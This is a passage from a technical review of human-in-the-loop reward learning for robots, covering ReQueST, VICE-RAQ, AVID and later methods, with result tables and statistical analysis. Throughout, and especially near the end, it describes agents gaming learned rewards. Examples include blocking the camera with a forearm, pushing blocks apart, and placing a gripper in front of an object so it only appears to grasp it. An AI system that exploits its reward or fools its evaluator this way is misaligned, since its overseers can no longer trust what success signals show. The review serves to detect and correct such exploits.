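When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit classifier and the navigation agent under the same conditions as in training, labelling real data worked at least as well as ReQueST. A robot that learns to push a mug at the table where it will later work also operates under its training conditions, so asking about imagined states would make its training safer but wouldn't necessarily produce a better reward model.

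Car racing is the exception, because ReQueST did best there even without a change between training and test. The real trajectories were too similar and seldom showed the car off the road, so classifiers trained on them could not tell safe states from unsafe ones.

In a further comparison, the program sampled imagined states at random instead of optimising the four objectives. ReQueST did much better than this version in car racing and learned faster in the other two tasks, so the choice of which states to ask about also mattered.

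### Removing one kind of question at a time

To find out how much each objective contributed, Reddy and colleagues dropped them one by one:

| Task | What the researchers measured | Disagreement queries dropped | High-reward queries dropped | Low-reward queries dropped | Novelty queries dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Probability given to the correct labels | Worse | Not used | Not used | Worse early, better later |
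| Navigation | Accuracy over the whole map | Worse | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Car racing | Reward earned by the agent | Less harm than dropping low-reward queries | Less harm than dropping low-reward queries | Largest loss | Less harm than dropping low-reward queries |

The novelty queries for digits became repetitive later in training. They were far from the labelled images by the program's measure of distance but looked like the same few digits, so they wasted questions. In car racing, the low-reward queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible. The classifiers would otherwise have had too few examples of this.

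Uncertainty sampling usually does well on measures like accuracy over the whole map, so the navigation result may not be evidence against asking about high-scoring states. The other three kinds of query could also correct the false positive, since the novelty queries visited the upper-right corner too. Nobody tested an agent trained with high-reward queries alone.

### Realistic or informative

A search that only maximises the predicted reward can produce an image that no camera would record. In this example, ReQueST is looking for a high-scoring image of the mug task and has three candidates. The numbers are invented, and $J$ is just the classifier's score.

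| Imagined picture | $J$ | $\log p_\phi$ | Total, $\lambda = 0$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Total, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured static | 0.99 | −40 | 0.99 | 0.59 | −7.01 |
| Forearm across the lens | 0.90 | −6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.30 |
| Mug beside the coaster | 0.60 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

With no realism term, the program shows the person the static, and their "no" corrects a false positive that the robot could never reach. With a small $\lambda$, the program finds the forearm trick before the robot does, but with a large $\lambda$ it shows a common near miss instead.

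The best value of $\lambda$ in the experiments depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for digits. Navigation needed $\lambda = 0$, but the researchers had designed that task so that realistic queries would fail. Car racing worked best with the strictest setting, $\lambda = \infty$, where the program chooses only the actions and the dynamics model determines the imagined states that follow.

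In car racing, even a high finite $\lambda$ produced incomprehensible pictures. Reddy and colleagues therefore began each imagined drive from a real recorded state and restricted how the search could alter the predictions. Their simulated user could still label a garbled picture, so the experiments probably understate how much of a problem unrealistic queries would be for a human user.

### Human labellers in a three-dimensional world

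Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

Random movement would have sent the agent over the edge many times before the dynamics model had learned anything. So 20 contractors explored the arena by keyboard, told to go everywhere but not to fall. They spent 160 person-hours on 15,000 trajectories. The dynamics model then trained on 8 graphics processors for about two weeks.

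To label the reward, a contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. The first round used 500 clips of random actions. The second used 200 clips that the program had optimised, half for high predicted reward and half for low. Both rounds together took 10 person-hours. In a later test with smaller data sets, the benefit of more drawings levelled off at about 250.

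The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the size of the arena. All of its falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing the trajectories with falls from the data did not significantly change how safe the trained agent was.

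In another version of the arena, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent received a reward that depended on the distance between two red blocks. It pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely performed the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task there. ReQueST computed its reward from predicted images, so moving the blocks could not raise it in the same way, and the contractors had also marked being close to a block as bad.

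Rahtz and colleagues also tried the simpler labels good, unsafe and neutral, where "good" meant that the agent had just eaten an apple. This experiment is the most relevant to a success classifier, and it failed. The agent barely managed one apple per attempt. The 500 random clips in the first round gave the reward model only about 10 examples of success to learn from. The researchers also suspect that this kind of reward gives the search too little guidance, because small changes to the actions usually don't change the predicted reward.

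Yes-or-no questions about success would have the same difficulty without the seed examples that RAQ and VICE-RAQ start from. The 2019 ReQueST experiments also began with labelled demonstrations in navigation and car racing. The contractors were allowed to eat apples while exploring, so labelling some of those recordings would have provided more examples with little extra work.

The drawn curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a rule that paid a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back. This reward exploitation came from the hand-written rule, so more labels could not correct it.

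Other failures came from the imagined pictures. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours, which made them harder to judge and caused the reward model to make errors. Planning was also far too slow for a robot arm, taking around 15 minutes on 50 machines for an attempt that lasted about 15 seconds of play.

The method also needs states that are close to danger without being dangerous, so that people can demonstrate where the danger begins. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there are almost no states between a safe grip and a broken cup. Training the dynamics model on plastic cups might help, if its predictions also hold for porcelain.

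### Faster ways to produce the questions

ReQueST requires a label for every step of an imagined trajectory. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) criticises this burden and asks people to compare whole trajectories instead. The agent plans by generating many action sequences, keeping those with the highest predicted reward and generating new ones nearby. The program saves some sequences from every round of planning and asks the person to compare the pairs with the greatest information gain. Sequences from the later rounds are those the agent currently predicts to be good, so the person can correct a misguided reward quickly. Generating the questions takes almost no extra computation when the agent has to plan anyway.

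In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) measured how long a human user of ReQueST waits. In the car racing game, the program took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate one imagined drive of 50 steps. Their best ReQueST model used 75 drives and 3,675 labels. The user spent about 102 minutes labelling and 242 minutes waiting, nearly six hours in total.

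Their alternative is to let the user drive inside the learned model with the arrow keys, deliberately including mistakes such as driving onto the grass. Ten drives took five minutes. With 2,205 labels on clips from these drives, which took about an hour to give, the car earned a higher average reward than with ReQueST. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.06, with 10 test drives per method), and the car left the road about as often with either method. The time saving is much clearer. Even with the same number of labels, a ReQueST user would have waited 145 minutes.

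The user's clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4 for ReQueST's. But the user creates them before any reward model exists, so they cannot target the model's false positives. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of optimised queries afterwards to cover regions the user missed. If the main worry is exploitation of the reward model, a round of high-reward queries would be the natural choice.

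Garbled pictures were still a problem in 2026. The interface let labellers skip unclear questions, and two labellers skipped the same 172 of 600 comparisons, partly because the learned model had produced objects or scenes that made no sense. That model was small and followed a 2018 design.

### Larger world models

More recent robot systems use large video models to predict what will happen, but mostly to train or test policies rather than to question a person. *WMPO* (2025) trains a policy on imagined attempts, which are scored by a success classifier trained on real recordings. An attempt counts as a success if any short clip within it scores above a threshold, so false positives are more likely for long attempts. If each of 50 clips had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing, about 40% of failed attempts would count as successes. The real rate would be lower because neighbouring clips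 look alike, but a policy trained on this reward can still earn it for a failed attempt with just one misclassified clip.

*PRIMT* (2025) is closer to ReQueST because it generates trajectories to compare. Large pretrained models both produce and judge the trajectories, so there is no wait for a person, but any mistake the models share goes uncorrected.

An imagined success can also be wrong because of the video model, which may show the mug arriving on the coaster after a movement that would have missed it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) therefore screens imagined attempts for consistency with the robot's actions as well as for progress on the task. *OSCAR* (2026) pairs imagined attempts with videos of the real robot starting from the same first frame. People judged the real videos and a vision-language model judged the imagined ones, and their verdicts sometimes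 differed. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a success classifier inside one learned model but doesn't train a reward model inside another, because the second learned model isn't accurate enough to use for improving a policy.

A person who labels an imagined attempt should therefore say both whether the picture shows success and whether the robot's actions could have produced what it shows. If the picture shows a failure that scored highly, it should be added to the classifier's training set with that label. If it shows a success that the actions could not have produced, the dynamics model needs more data, and labelling the picture "no" would train the classifier to reject real successes.

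## What the method achieved in simulation and on real robots

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* tested RAQ and VICE-RAQ in 2019 on three simulated tasks and three real ones. Smith and colleagues tested AVID on two longer tasks soon afterwards, at the same university and with the same model of robot arm. Robot learning has changed a lot since then, so the success rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons between methods still matter because little later work has measured what yes-or-no answers add to a success classifier.

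### Three simulated tasks

In simulation, the policy controlled an arm modelled on the Sawyer, an industrial robot with seven joints. The policy's only input was a 48 × 48 pixel colour image of the scene, so it did not receive the position of the gripper as separate data.

| Task | Starting position | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | Mug anywhere in an area of 20 × 15 cm | Mug within 3 cm of the goal |
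| Open a cabinet door with a hook | Door closed in half of the attempts, otherwise open by up to 15 degrees | Door open by 45 degrees |
| Pick up a tennis ball | Ball anywhere in an area of 10 × 10 cm | Ball within 3 cm of a point 20 cm above the table |

Each task came with ten images of success. Singh and colleagues compared VICE-RAQ with RAQ, their modified VICE, a fixed classifier, and a sparse true reward, which the simulator gives only when the task is done. They trained each method on each task with five different random seeds.

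| Task | VICE-RAQ | VICE | RAQ | Fixed classifier | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | All runs succeed | All runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Some runs succeed |
| Door | Success rate near 100% in all runs | Some runs succeed | Some runs succeed | At most one run succeeds | At most one run succeeds |
| Ball | Best by a wide margin | Slightly better than RAQ | Slightly worse than VICE | Most runs fail | Most runs fail |

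The paper describes RAQ's results on the mug task inconsistently. The main text lists RAQ among the methods that solved the task only in some runs, but the learning-curve caption describes it as comparable to VICE-RAQ.

Although the true reward contained no errors, it did badly because an untrained arm almost never lifts a ball to the right spot by accident. This fits the earlier result with the four-legged robot, where a gradual reward also worked better than a correct one. However, the arm result doesn't show that the learned reward was accurate.

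Mixup, which blends training images, greatly improved results on the door and ball tasks but slightly worsened them on the mug task. These runs used $\alpha = 1$, which makes every blending weight between 0 and 1 equally likely. The researchers also tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates per 1,000 steps. Ten worked well almost everywhere, though VICE-RAQ did slightly better with five on the door task. They then trained everything again with the chosen settings and reported only the new runs, so the results do not include lucky runs from the tuning stage. Such tuning is practical in a simulator, which can detect when the task is done and repeat runs easily. Someone training a real robot on a new task would have to choose the settings another way.

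Five runs are enough to detect only large differences. If one method succeeds in all five runs and another in one, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.048, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the methods were equally reliable. For five successes against three, the p-value is 0.44. VICE-RAQ's advantage over the fixed classifier on the door task is therefore reasonably well supported, but where another method succeeded in "some runs", its advantage could be luck.

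### Three tasks on a real arm

The real-robot experiments used a Sawyer arm and 84 × 84 pixel images, again with no information about the arm's position. The user supplied 80 images of success for each task.

In the first task, the robot had to push a mug from varying starting positions until it was completely within a coaster. In the second, it started with a cloth in its gripper above a box and had to drape it over the box without wrinkles. In the third, it started with a book in its gripper, at a random position, and had to insert it into any empty slot on a shelf. Training times ranged from 90 minutes for the mug to four hours for the cloth. The table shows each trained policy's success rate over ten trials.

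| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The four methods differ in whether they use a person's answers and whether they use negatives from the replay buffer. VICE-RAQ uses both, RAQ uses only the answers, VICE uses only the negatives, and the fixed classifier uses neither. Comparing their results on each task can help show which ingredient mattered.

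On the real mug task, the robot learned only when it asked people questions. Asking questions alone gave a 60% success rate, and adding negatives from the buffer raised it to 100%. Both methods that didn't ask questions failed in every trial, including VICE, which uses those negatives. This is odd, because VICE solved the simulated version of the task in all five runs, with an eighth as many images of success.

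Singh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The photographs may have differed from the robot's own images in some irrelevant way, such as the position of the arm, so that a classifier could separate the two sets without using the mug. A "yes" answer would help because it adds a positive example that the robot itself produced. A simulator can render both kinds of image in the same scene, which would remove this shortcut. But nobody has tested this explanation, and VICE did learn the cloth task from the same kind of photographs.

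The robot needed one of the method's two components to drape the cloth, and either was enough. RAQ with 50 answers and VICE without any answers each succeeded in all ten trials.

The researchers also trained a cloth-draping policy with a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its goal position. The policy moved the gripper straight to the goal and failed, because no straight path drapes the cloth properly. The researchers take this as evidence that the task requires vision, but the comparison changes two things at once, since this policy received neither a camera image nor a reward based on one.

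Success with one cloth and one box may not extend to other fabrics and tasks. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a robot that had to fold a sock. The researchers first wrote a rule based on the sock's shape and area, which had false positive and false negative rates of around 20% each. They then trained a classifier on 200 successful demonstrations and about 700 attempts they labelled by hand, several times the 130 images and answers used in the draping experiment. It still misjudged about 15% of the validation images. A classifier with this error rate might still be useful for training a policy if its errors lie in states the robot seldom reaches, but it would be unreliable for checking whether the sock is folded.

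The book task required both answers and negatives for consistent success. RAQ failed in every trial, even though it used 75 answers, the most of any experiment. Singh and colleagues don't report why. Perhaps the varied starting positions gave the robot more ways to fool the classifier than 75 labeled images could correct. VICE, which used thousands of negatives and no answers, succeeded in six of ten trials.

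The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of classifiers over a single goal image. The policy trained with VICE-RAQ usually chose the slot nearest the arm, where it could start collecting a high reward sooner. Singh and colleagues argue that a robot trained to match one goal image would carry the book to the same slot from every starting position, although they did not train such a robot. The photographs of success already covered both slots the robot used, so the experiment doesn't test whether queries can teach the classifier a kind of success that the user forgot to photograph.

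The fixed classifier's 0% results also call for some caution. Both it and RAQ need images of failure at the start, and the paper does not give their number or source. Singh and colleagues note that exploitation of the classifier depends strongly on these images. A fixed classifier trained with a thousand varied failures might have done better than 0%.

### How far ten trials reach

A policy that succeeds in all ten trials need not be perfect. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of ten successes in a row is $p^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives $p = 0.69$, which is the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval. The corresponding intervals for the real results are:

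| Successes in ten trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 0% to 31% |

The policies trained with VICE-RAQ succeeded in all 30 trials across the three tasks. By the same calculation, their average success rate is at least 88%, though the rate on one of the tasks could be well below that.

The intervals for ten and six successes overlap, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.087 for the difference, so it is uncertain whether the answers improved on VICE at the bookshelf or whether the buffer improved on RAQ with the mug. The difference between six successes and none is clearer (p = 0.011), and there is hardly any doubt about the difference between ten and none.

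These calculations apply only to the particular policies that the researchers tested. A claim about a method concerns all the policies it might produce, and each training run can turn out differently. Let $\theta$ be the success rate of the policy from one run, with variance $\tau^2$ between runs. With $k$ runs and $n$ trials of each policy, the variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{kn}.$$

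More trials reduce only the second term. If a method's runs produced a perfect policy half the time and a useless one otherwise, testing a single run ten times would give ten successes or none, and a thousand further trials would add nothing. If two copies of this method were trained once each and compared, one would score 100% and the other 0% half the time.

Singh and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each method on the real robot, and Singh's article about the project gives no count either. Each run took 90 minutes to four hours, so they may have trained each method only once. In simulation, some runs of both VICE and RAQ succeeded on the door task and others failed, so VICE's complete failure with the mug may have been one bad run.

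The consistency of the results across tasks is better evidence than any single percentage. VICE-RAQ did better than VICE on four of the six tasks, three simulated and three real, and equally well on the other two. If neither method had an advantage, one of them would still win all four comparisons that weren't tied about one time in eight. The five repeated runs in simulation also support VICE-RAQ, because its results varied less by the end of training than those of VICE and RAQ. Still, the researchers who invented VICE-RAQ ran all six comparisons.

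### A control with equal labels

VICE-RAQ had more human input than VICE. For the mug, a person supplied 80 photographs to both methods and then answered 25 questions for VICE-RAQ. The improvement could come from choosing good states to ask about, from asking during training, or simply from having more labelled images. A fairer comparison would use the same total for each method:

| Training condition for the mug | What the comparison would reveal |
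|---|---|
| VICE with 105 photographs | Whether more photographs work as well as answers |
| VICE with 80 photographs and 25 questions about random recent states | Whether the top-score rule matters |
| VICE-RAQ with 80 photographs and 10 or 50 questions | Whether the number of questions matters |

The published results include none of these conditions and don't report how many answers were "yes". VICE-RAQ learned the mug task from 85 positive examples if the person answered "yes" to five of the 25 questions, or from 105 if every answer was "yes".

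Repeating these conditions five times each on the real mug task would take 20 runs, or 30 hours of robot time, counting the last row as two conditions. That is a modest experiment for a laboratory with a robot arm, and the simulated tasks would be even easier to repeat because the code is public.

### AVID's coffee and cup tasks

Smith and colleagues tested AVID on two tasks that require several skills in sequence. In the first, a Sawyer arm had to pick up a cup, put it into a coffee machine and press the button. In the second, the arm had to grasp a drawer handle, open the drawer, rise out of the way, pick up the cup inside and place it on top of the drawer.

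They compared AVID with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions a person chose while steering the robot by remote control. These recordings show which motor commands the robot should use, information that AVID can't get from its videos of a person's hand. The next table gives the share of ten trials in which the robot completed the whole task, with exact 95% intervals.

| Method | Coffee | Cup |
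|---|---|---|
| AVID | 80% (44% to 97%) | 70% (35% to 93%) |
| Behavioural cloning | 90% (55% to 99.7%) | 40% (12% to 74%) |

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, even for the cup task, where AVID looks much better (p = 0.37). The results by stage are more informative. AVID completed the first three stages of the cup task in all ten trials, then failed twice when picking up the cup and once when placing it. The cloned policy also opened the drawer every time, but it failed four times when lifting its arm out of the way and twice when placing the cup. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer tasks are harder to learn without separate training for each stage. AVID's failures were mostly small errors, such as knocking the cup over or narrowly missing it.

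AVID's scores measure the policy and the classifier together, because the robot could detect that a stage had failed, return to the start of that stage and try again without a person's help. The cloned policy could not do this. If a single attempt at a stage succeeds half the time and the classifier recognises every failure, the robot completes the stage within three attempts $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time. A person's answers during training could also have made retrying more effective, because a classifier with fewer false positives is less likely to let the robot carry on after a failure.

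The second concerns the coffee machine's button. It was hard to see whether the robot had pressed it, so the researchers counted the stage as a success if the gripper stopped within 5 cm above the button. From there, a pre-programmed downward movement always worked.

Four other methods never completed either task. One translated whole videos of a person into robot images and cloned them. It picked up the coffee cup in seven trials but got no further than the machine. Another cloned recordings of the robot with the actions withheld. A third rewarded the robot for matching a demonstration in a learned space of image features. The last kept AVID's stages, automatic resets and key presses but planned by predicting future pixels instead of a compact description of the scene.

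The failure of this last method shows that key presses alone are not sufficient, though its prediction model also took too much computation to update during practice. It is unknown whether key presses are necessary, because none of the comparisons tests a version of AVID with only the key presses removed. That version would be easy to build, since the robot could treat a stage as complete when the classifier's score passed 0.8.

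That version could be expected to do worse, because AVID's initial images of success came from an image-translation network, which sometimes drew the gripper in the wrong place or deformed the cup. Each "yes" added a real image of the robot at the end of a stage, and each "no" added a failure that the classifier had just rated as a success. Smith and colleagues credit this further training with reducing false positives and compensating for the faulty images. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report the classifier's accuracy before and after the training.

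The researchers put the total robot time for the coffee task at about 180 minutes. Only about an hour of this was practice, and much of the rest was presumably spent on random movements used to train the image models. The demonstrations and other recordings of a person took another 20 minutes.

### Later experiments with related methods

No one appears to have published a reproduction of VICE-RAQ or used it as a baseline in a later paper. The closest test on a real robot is in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019). Hartikainen had also worked on VICE-RAQ. The task was to turn a valve 180 degrees with a nine-jointed robot hand, using images of 32 × 32 pixels.

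Every 10,000 steps, their method shows a person the final states of several recent attempts, and the person picks the one closest to the desired result. The chosen state $g$ becomes the robot's goal. A separate network learns the expected number of steps $d(s, g)$ that the current policy takes to get from a state $s$ to the goal, and the reward is $-d(s, g)$. The robot soon reaches the goal and explores beyond it, so the next set of final states usually includes a better one. Even when every attempt has failed, the person's choice moves the goal closer to the desired result, unlike a "no" in VICE-RAQ.

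The hand learned the valve task in eight hours with ten questions, all asked in the first four hours. Its final error was similar to that of a policy trained with a carefully designed true reward and to that of VICE, which received 20 photographs of the goal at the start and asked no questions. The valve was the second real task, after the cloth, that VICE learned without queries. Hartikainen and colleagues stress that answering questions takes less effort than providing photographs, because a person can choose between pictures by pressing a button but has to arrange the scene for every photograph.

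Later research on learning from images or states of success has mostly looked for improvements that don't require people to label states during training. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites VICE-RAQ as earlier work but compares its own method with other methods. The best of those baselines has no classifier and gives a reward of 1 to the user's examples of success and 0 to everything the robot does. It performed significantly better than a baseline with a learned reward model.

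Removing the classifier does not remove the problem of misleading reward, because the critic can make similar mistakes. In the simulated tasks with a Franka Panda arm, the critic sometimes estimated more future reward for an ordinary state than for a completed task, and the policy pursued the error. Ablett and colleagues therefore penalise the critic whenever its estimate $Q(s,a)$ exceeds the average value of the success examples:

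$$\lambda\,\big(\max(Q(s,a) - Q_{\max},\, 0)\big)^2, \qquad Q_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\,[V(s^*)].$$

Here $s^*$ is an example of success, $V$ is its estimated value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A matching term penalises estimates that are impossibly low. This correction needs no new labels because it relies on the fact that nothing should be worth more than finishing the task. It can't correct a wrong reward, such as when the examples don't show what the user wanted.

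The robot was also given examples of simpler skills, such as reaching and grasping, and practised these alongside the main task. With 50 examples for each task or skill, a real Panda arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while the best baseline solved neither task. The robot got object positions from printed markers, so these experiments avoid the difficulty of judging success from raw images.

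Later work continued to use VICE without the queries, for example in *Self-Improving Robots*. *SERL* offers two ways to train a reward classifier, either with VICE or on labelled successes and failures. *PAKT*, from September 2026, trains a separate success classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a computer memory module. Each classifier uses a fixed, pretrained image network, so training adjusts only a small part of the model. Singh and colleagues had trained their whole classifier on images from a single task.

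*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a later form of selective questioning, SPARQ, on a cube-picking task for a UR5 arm. SPARQ uses the robot's progress, rather than a success classifier's score, to decide when to ask for feedback. It reached a 100% success rate, the same as a version that always asked, with about half as many questions. Without any feedback, the success rate was 61%.

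In the same experiment, a version that asked questions at random times learned more slowly and less steadily than SPARQ, which shows that the timing of questions can matter on at least one task. The 2019 experiments lacked this kind of control. The comparison doesn't settle which states to show someone who is correcting a success classifier, because SPARQ uses a different criterion and picking up a cube is a simple task.

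## Recognising when the queries are not working

Nobody has published an explanation of why RAQ failed at the bookshelf task, and a success rate measured after training isn't enough to identify the cause. Someone watching such a run can often narrow it down by comparing people's answers with the classifier's scores before and after retraining, and with what the robot does next.

### Successes that the person never sees

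The top-score rule shows a real success only if nothing else since the last query scored higher. In VICE-RAQ, successes that pile up in the buffer lower their own scores. In RAQ, a new shadow or a knocked camera can also lower the scores of successes. The queries are not working if several attempts end with the mug on the coaster but the questions keep showing something else. The reward curve may even fall while the robot improves.

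The person can also correct the classifier without being asked. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, gave the operator of a real robot arm a foot pedal for correcting the success classifier, which retrained after each correction of a false positive or false negative. The operator could therefore add a missed success to the training set, whatever its score. They added the pedal because a classifier with up to 95% precision on data collected beforehand can still make many mistakes once the robot starts to practise.

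The ablation experiments removed parts of the policy's training objective but kept the corrections, so it is unclear how much the pedal contributed. The pedal also relies on somebody watching the attempts. The operator was already watching, to take over when the robot went wrong, but a person who answers a question every few minutes is not watching the attempts.

An easier precaution is to take ten extra photographs of success, keep them out of training, and log their scores throughout the run, along with the scores of ten ordinary failures. In VICE-RAQ, the ranking of the two groups matters more than their absolute scores. If the failures begin to outscore the successes, the top-score rule is probably selecting the wrong images. The person can then add new photographs or label lower-scoring states for a while.

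### Questions that repeat or tie

If RAQ keeps showing near-identical pictures, "yes" answers suggest that the questions are being wasted, and "no" answers suggest that the corrections are not working. In VICE-RAQ, it is normal for a rejected picture to come up two or three more times, because its score falls only with further training on the buffer.

To avoid wasted "yes" answers, the program can skip candidates that are very close to pictures the person has already accepted, as measured by the output of the classifier's last hidden layer. This measure may place a mug beside the coaster close to a mug on it, so the person should still see a skipped picture now and then. The program should not skip pictures that resemble rejected ones. If a rejected state scores highest again, the classifier still wrongly rates it as a success, and skipping the picture would hide the error.

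Many scores may also crowd together near 1. The classifier computes a number called the logit, which can take any value, and squeezes it into a probability:

| Logit | Score | Log-score reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |
| 18 | 1 (rounded) | 0 |

In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, every logit of 18 or more gives a score of exactly 1. If hundreds of images tie, a typical library function for finding the maximum returns the first of them. The person then sees the robot's behaviour from the start of the interval, which may be several minutes out of date.

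Ranking the images by logit breaks the ties, and VICE-RAQ does something similar when it ranks them by $f$. This changes which images the person is asked about but does not fix the reward. States with logits of 6 and 10 differ in reward by only about 0.0025, so training barely favours one over the other. If most of the robot's images score above 0.99 and the person can see that many of them are failures, the classifier needs more negatives, stronger mixup or fewer updates. Until the classifier is fixed, picking at random from the tied images gives a better idea of what the robot is doing than taking the first one in the list.

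### What to check after a "no"

If the robot in RAQ keeps using the same trick after a "no", the classifier's scores help locate the fault. The relevant ones are the score of the rejected image after retraining and the scores of similar images the robot has recorded since.

| Rejected image | Similar recent images | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Still high | High | Old data outweigh the new label |
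| Low | High | The correction is too narrow |
| Low | Low | The critic has not caught up |

Old data outweigh a new label when the training set is large and each answer triggers only a few updates. The reward classifiers in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) typically start with 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. If RAQ started with that many and made ten updates after each answer, using batches of 256 images as in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, the new image would appear about twice on average, and 12% of the time it would not appear at all. If RAQ started with 160 images, the new image would appear about 16 times on average.

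The program can reserve part of each batch for recent answers. If 32 of the 256 places go to the last ten answers, each of those appears about 32 times in ten updates. A mistaken answer gets the same extra weight, so the share should stay modest. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier periodically on all the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which worked with text, retrained its reward model 19 times during a run. Each time, it replaced the model's output layer with a random one and went once through all the labels collected so far, so old labels had no head start over new ones. Such retraining is practical for a robot if the classifier uses a fixed, pretrained image network and only a small part of it needs training.

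A correction is too narrow when the score of the rejected image falls but the policy finds a similar false positive nearby. For example, the person rejects an image in which the forearm covers the coaster from the left, and the next question shows the forearm a few centimetres further right. The answers are all "no", the pictures change gradually, and the highest score in each interval keeps returning to about 0.9. One remedy is to ask extra questions after each "no", as Smith and colleagues did in AVID. Another is to let the person reject a whole stretch of video at once, from the moment the arm stopped until it moved away, after checking that the stretch contains no real success.

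If both scores are low and the robot still hides the coaster, more "no" answers won't help. The classifier is already right, but the critic's estimates still reflect the earlier reward. Suppose the robot can hold its forearm in front of the lens indefinitely and, as for Singh and colleagues, each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Holding it there is worth about −11 in total at a score of 0.9, and about −391 at the corrected score of 0.02.

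The critic learns its estimate by adding the current reward to 0.99 times an earlier estimate of what follows, so one full round of learning closes only 1% of the gap. Soft actor-critic takes the earlier estimate from a second copy of the critic, which in these experiments moved 5% of the way towards the current critic at each update. Even if the critic fits its targets perfectly, the share of the gap that remains after $n$ updates is

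$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.01)^n.$$

The critic takes about 1,400 updates to close half the gap left by its old estimates. At one update per robot step and the speed of the real mug task, that is 20 minutes. The policy can change sooner, because only the ranking of its possible actions needs to change. The sensible response is to wait, or to train the critic more between questions. Resetting the critic removes the old estimates at once, but also discards everything else it has learned.

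The delay is worse if the program stores rewards instead of recomputing them. Zhao and colleagues store a reward of 10 with each successful step and −0.05 with every other step, so one false success left in the buffer offsets the penalties for 200 steps. Such a program should correct the stored reward along with the classifier.

### When the person makes the mistake

The examples so far have assumed correct answers, but people sometimes answer wrongly by accident, such as by pressing the wrong key. In VICE-RAQ, a single mistaken "yes" can greatly raise the score of a false positive. Suppose a false positive makes up 1% of the buffer and appears in no seed photograph. Its ideal score is 0 by the formula from the bookshelf example. If the person accepts one picture of it, that picture becomes 1 of 81 positives and the ideal score rises to 0.55.

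Researchers who train reward models on comparisons often soften the labels to guard against slips, so that a "yes" counts as 0.95 and a "no" as 0.05. *B-Pref* (2021) tried this with a simulated walking robot and a simulated teacher who made mistakes, and the gains were marginal. Letting the person undo an answer is probably more useful. The program can also repeat some earlier pictures without showing the first answer. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the two answers will differ for about 9.5% of the repeated pictures. A much higher rate suggests fatigue, bad pictures or an unclear definition of success.

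Repeating a question doesn't reveal a mistake that the person makes every time. In the best-known case, from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the mistake to people watching from a single viewpoint.

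No selection rule would have prevented this, because the person and the reward model saw the scene from the same view and made the same mistake. With yes-or-no questions, each wrong "yes" would have reinforced the trick, and the scores, the answers and the reward curve would all have looked excellent. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. On a real table, a striped mat or a second camera at a right angle to the first could do the same.

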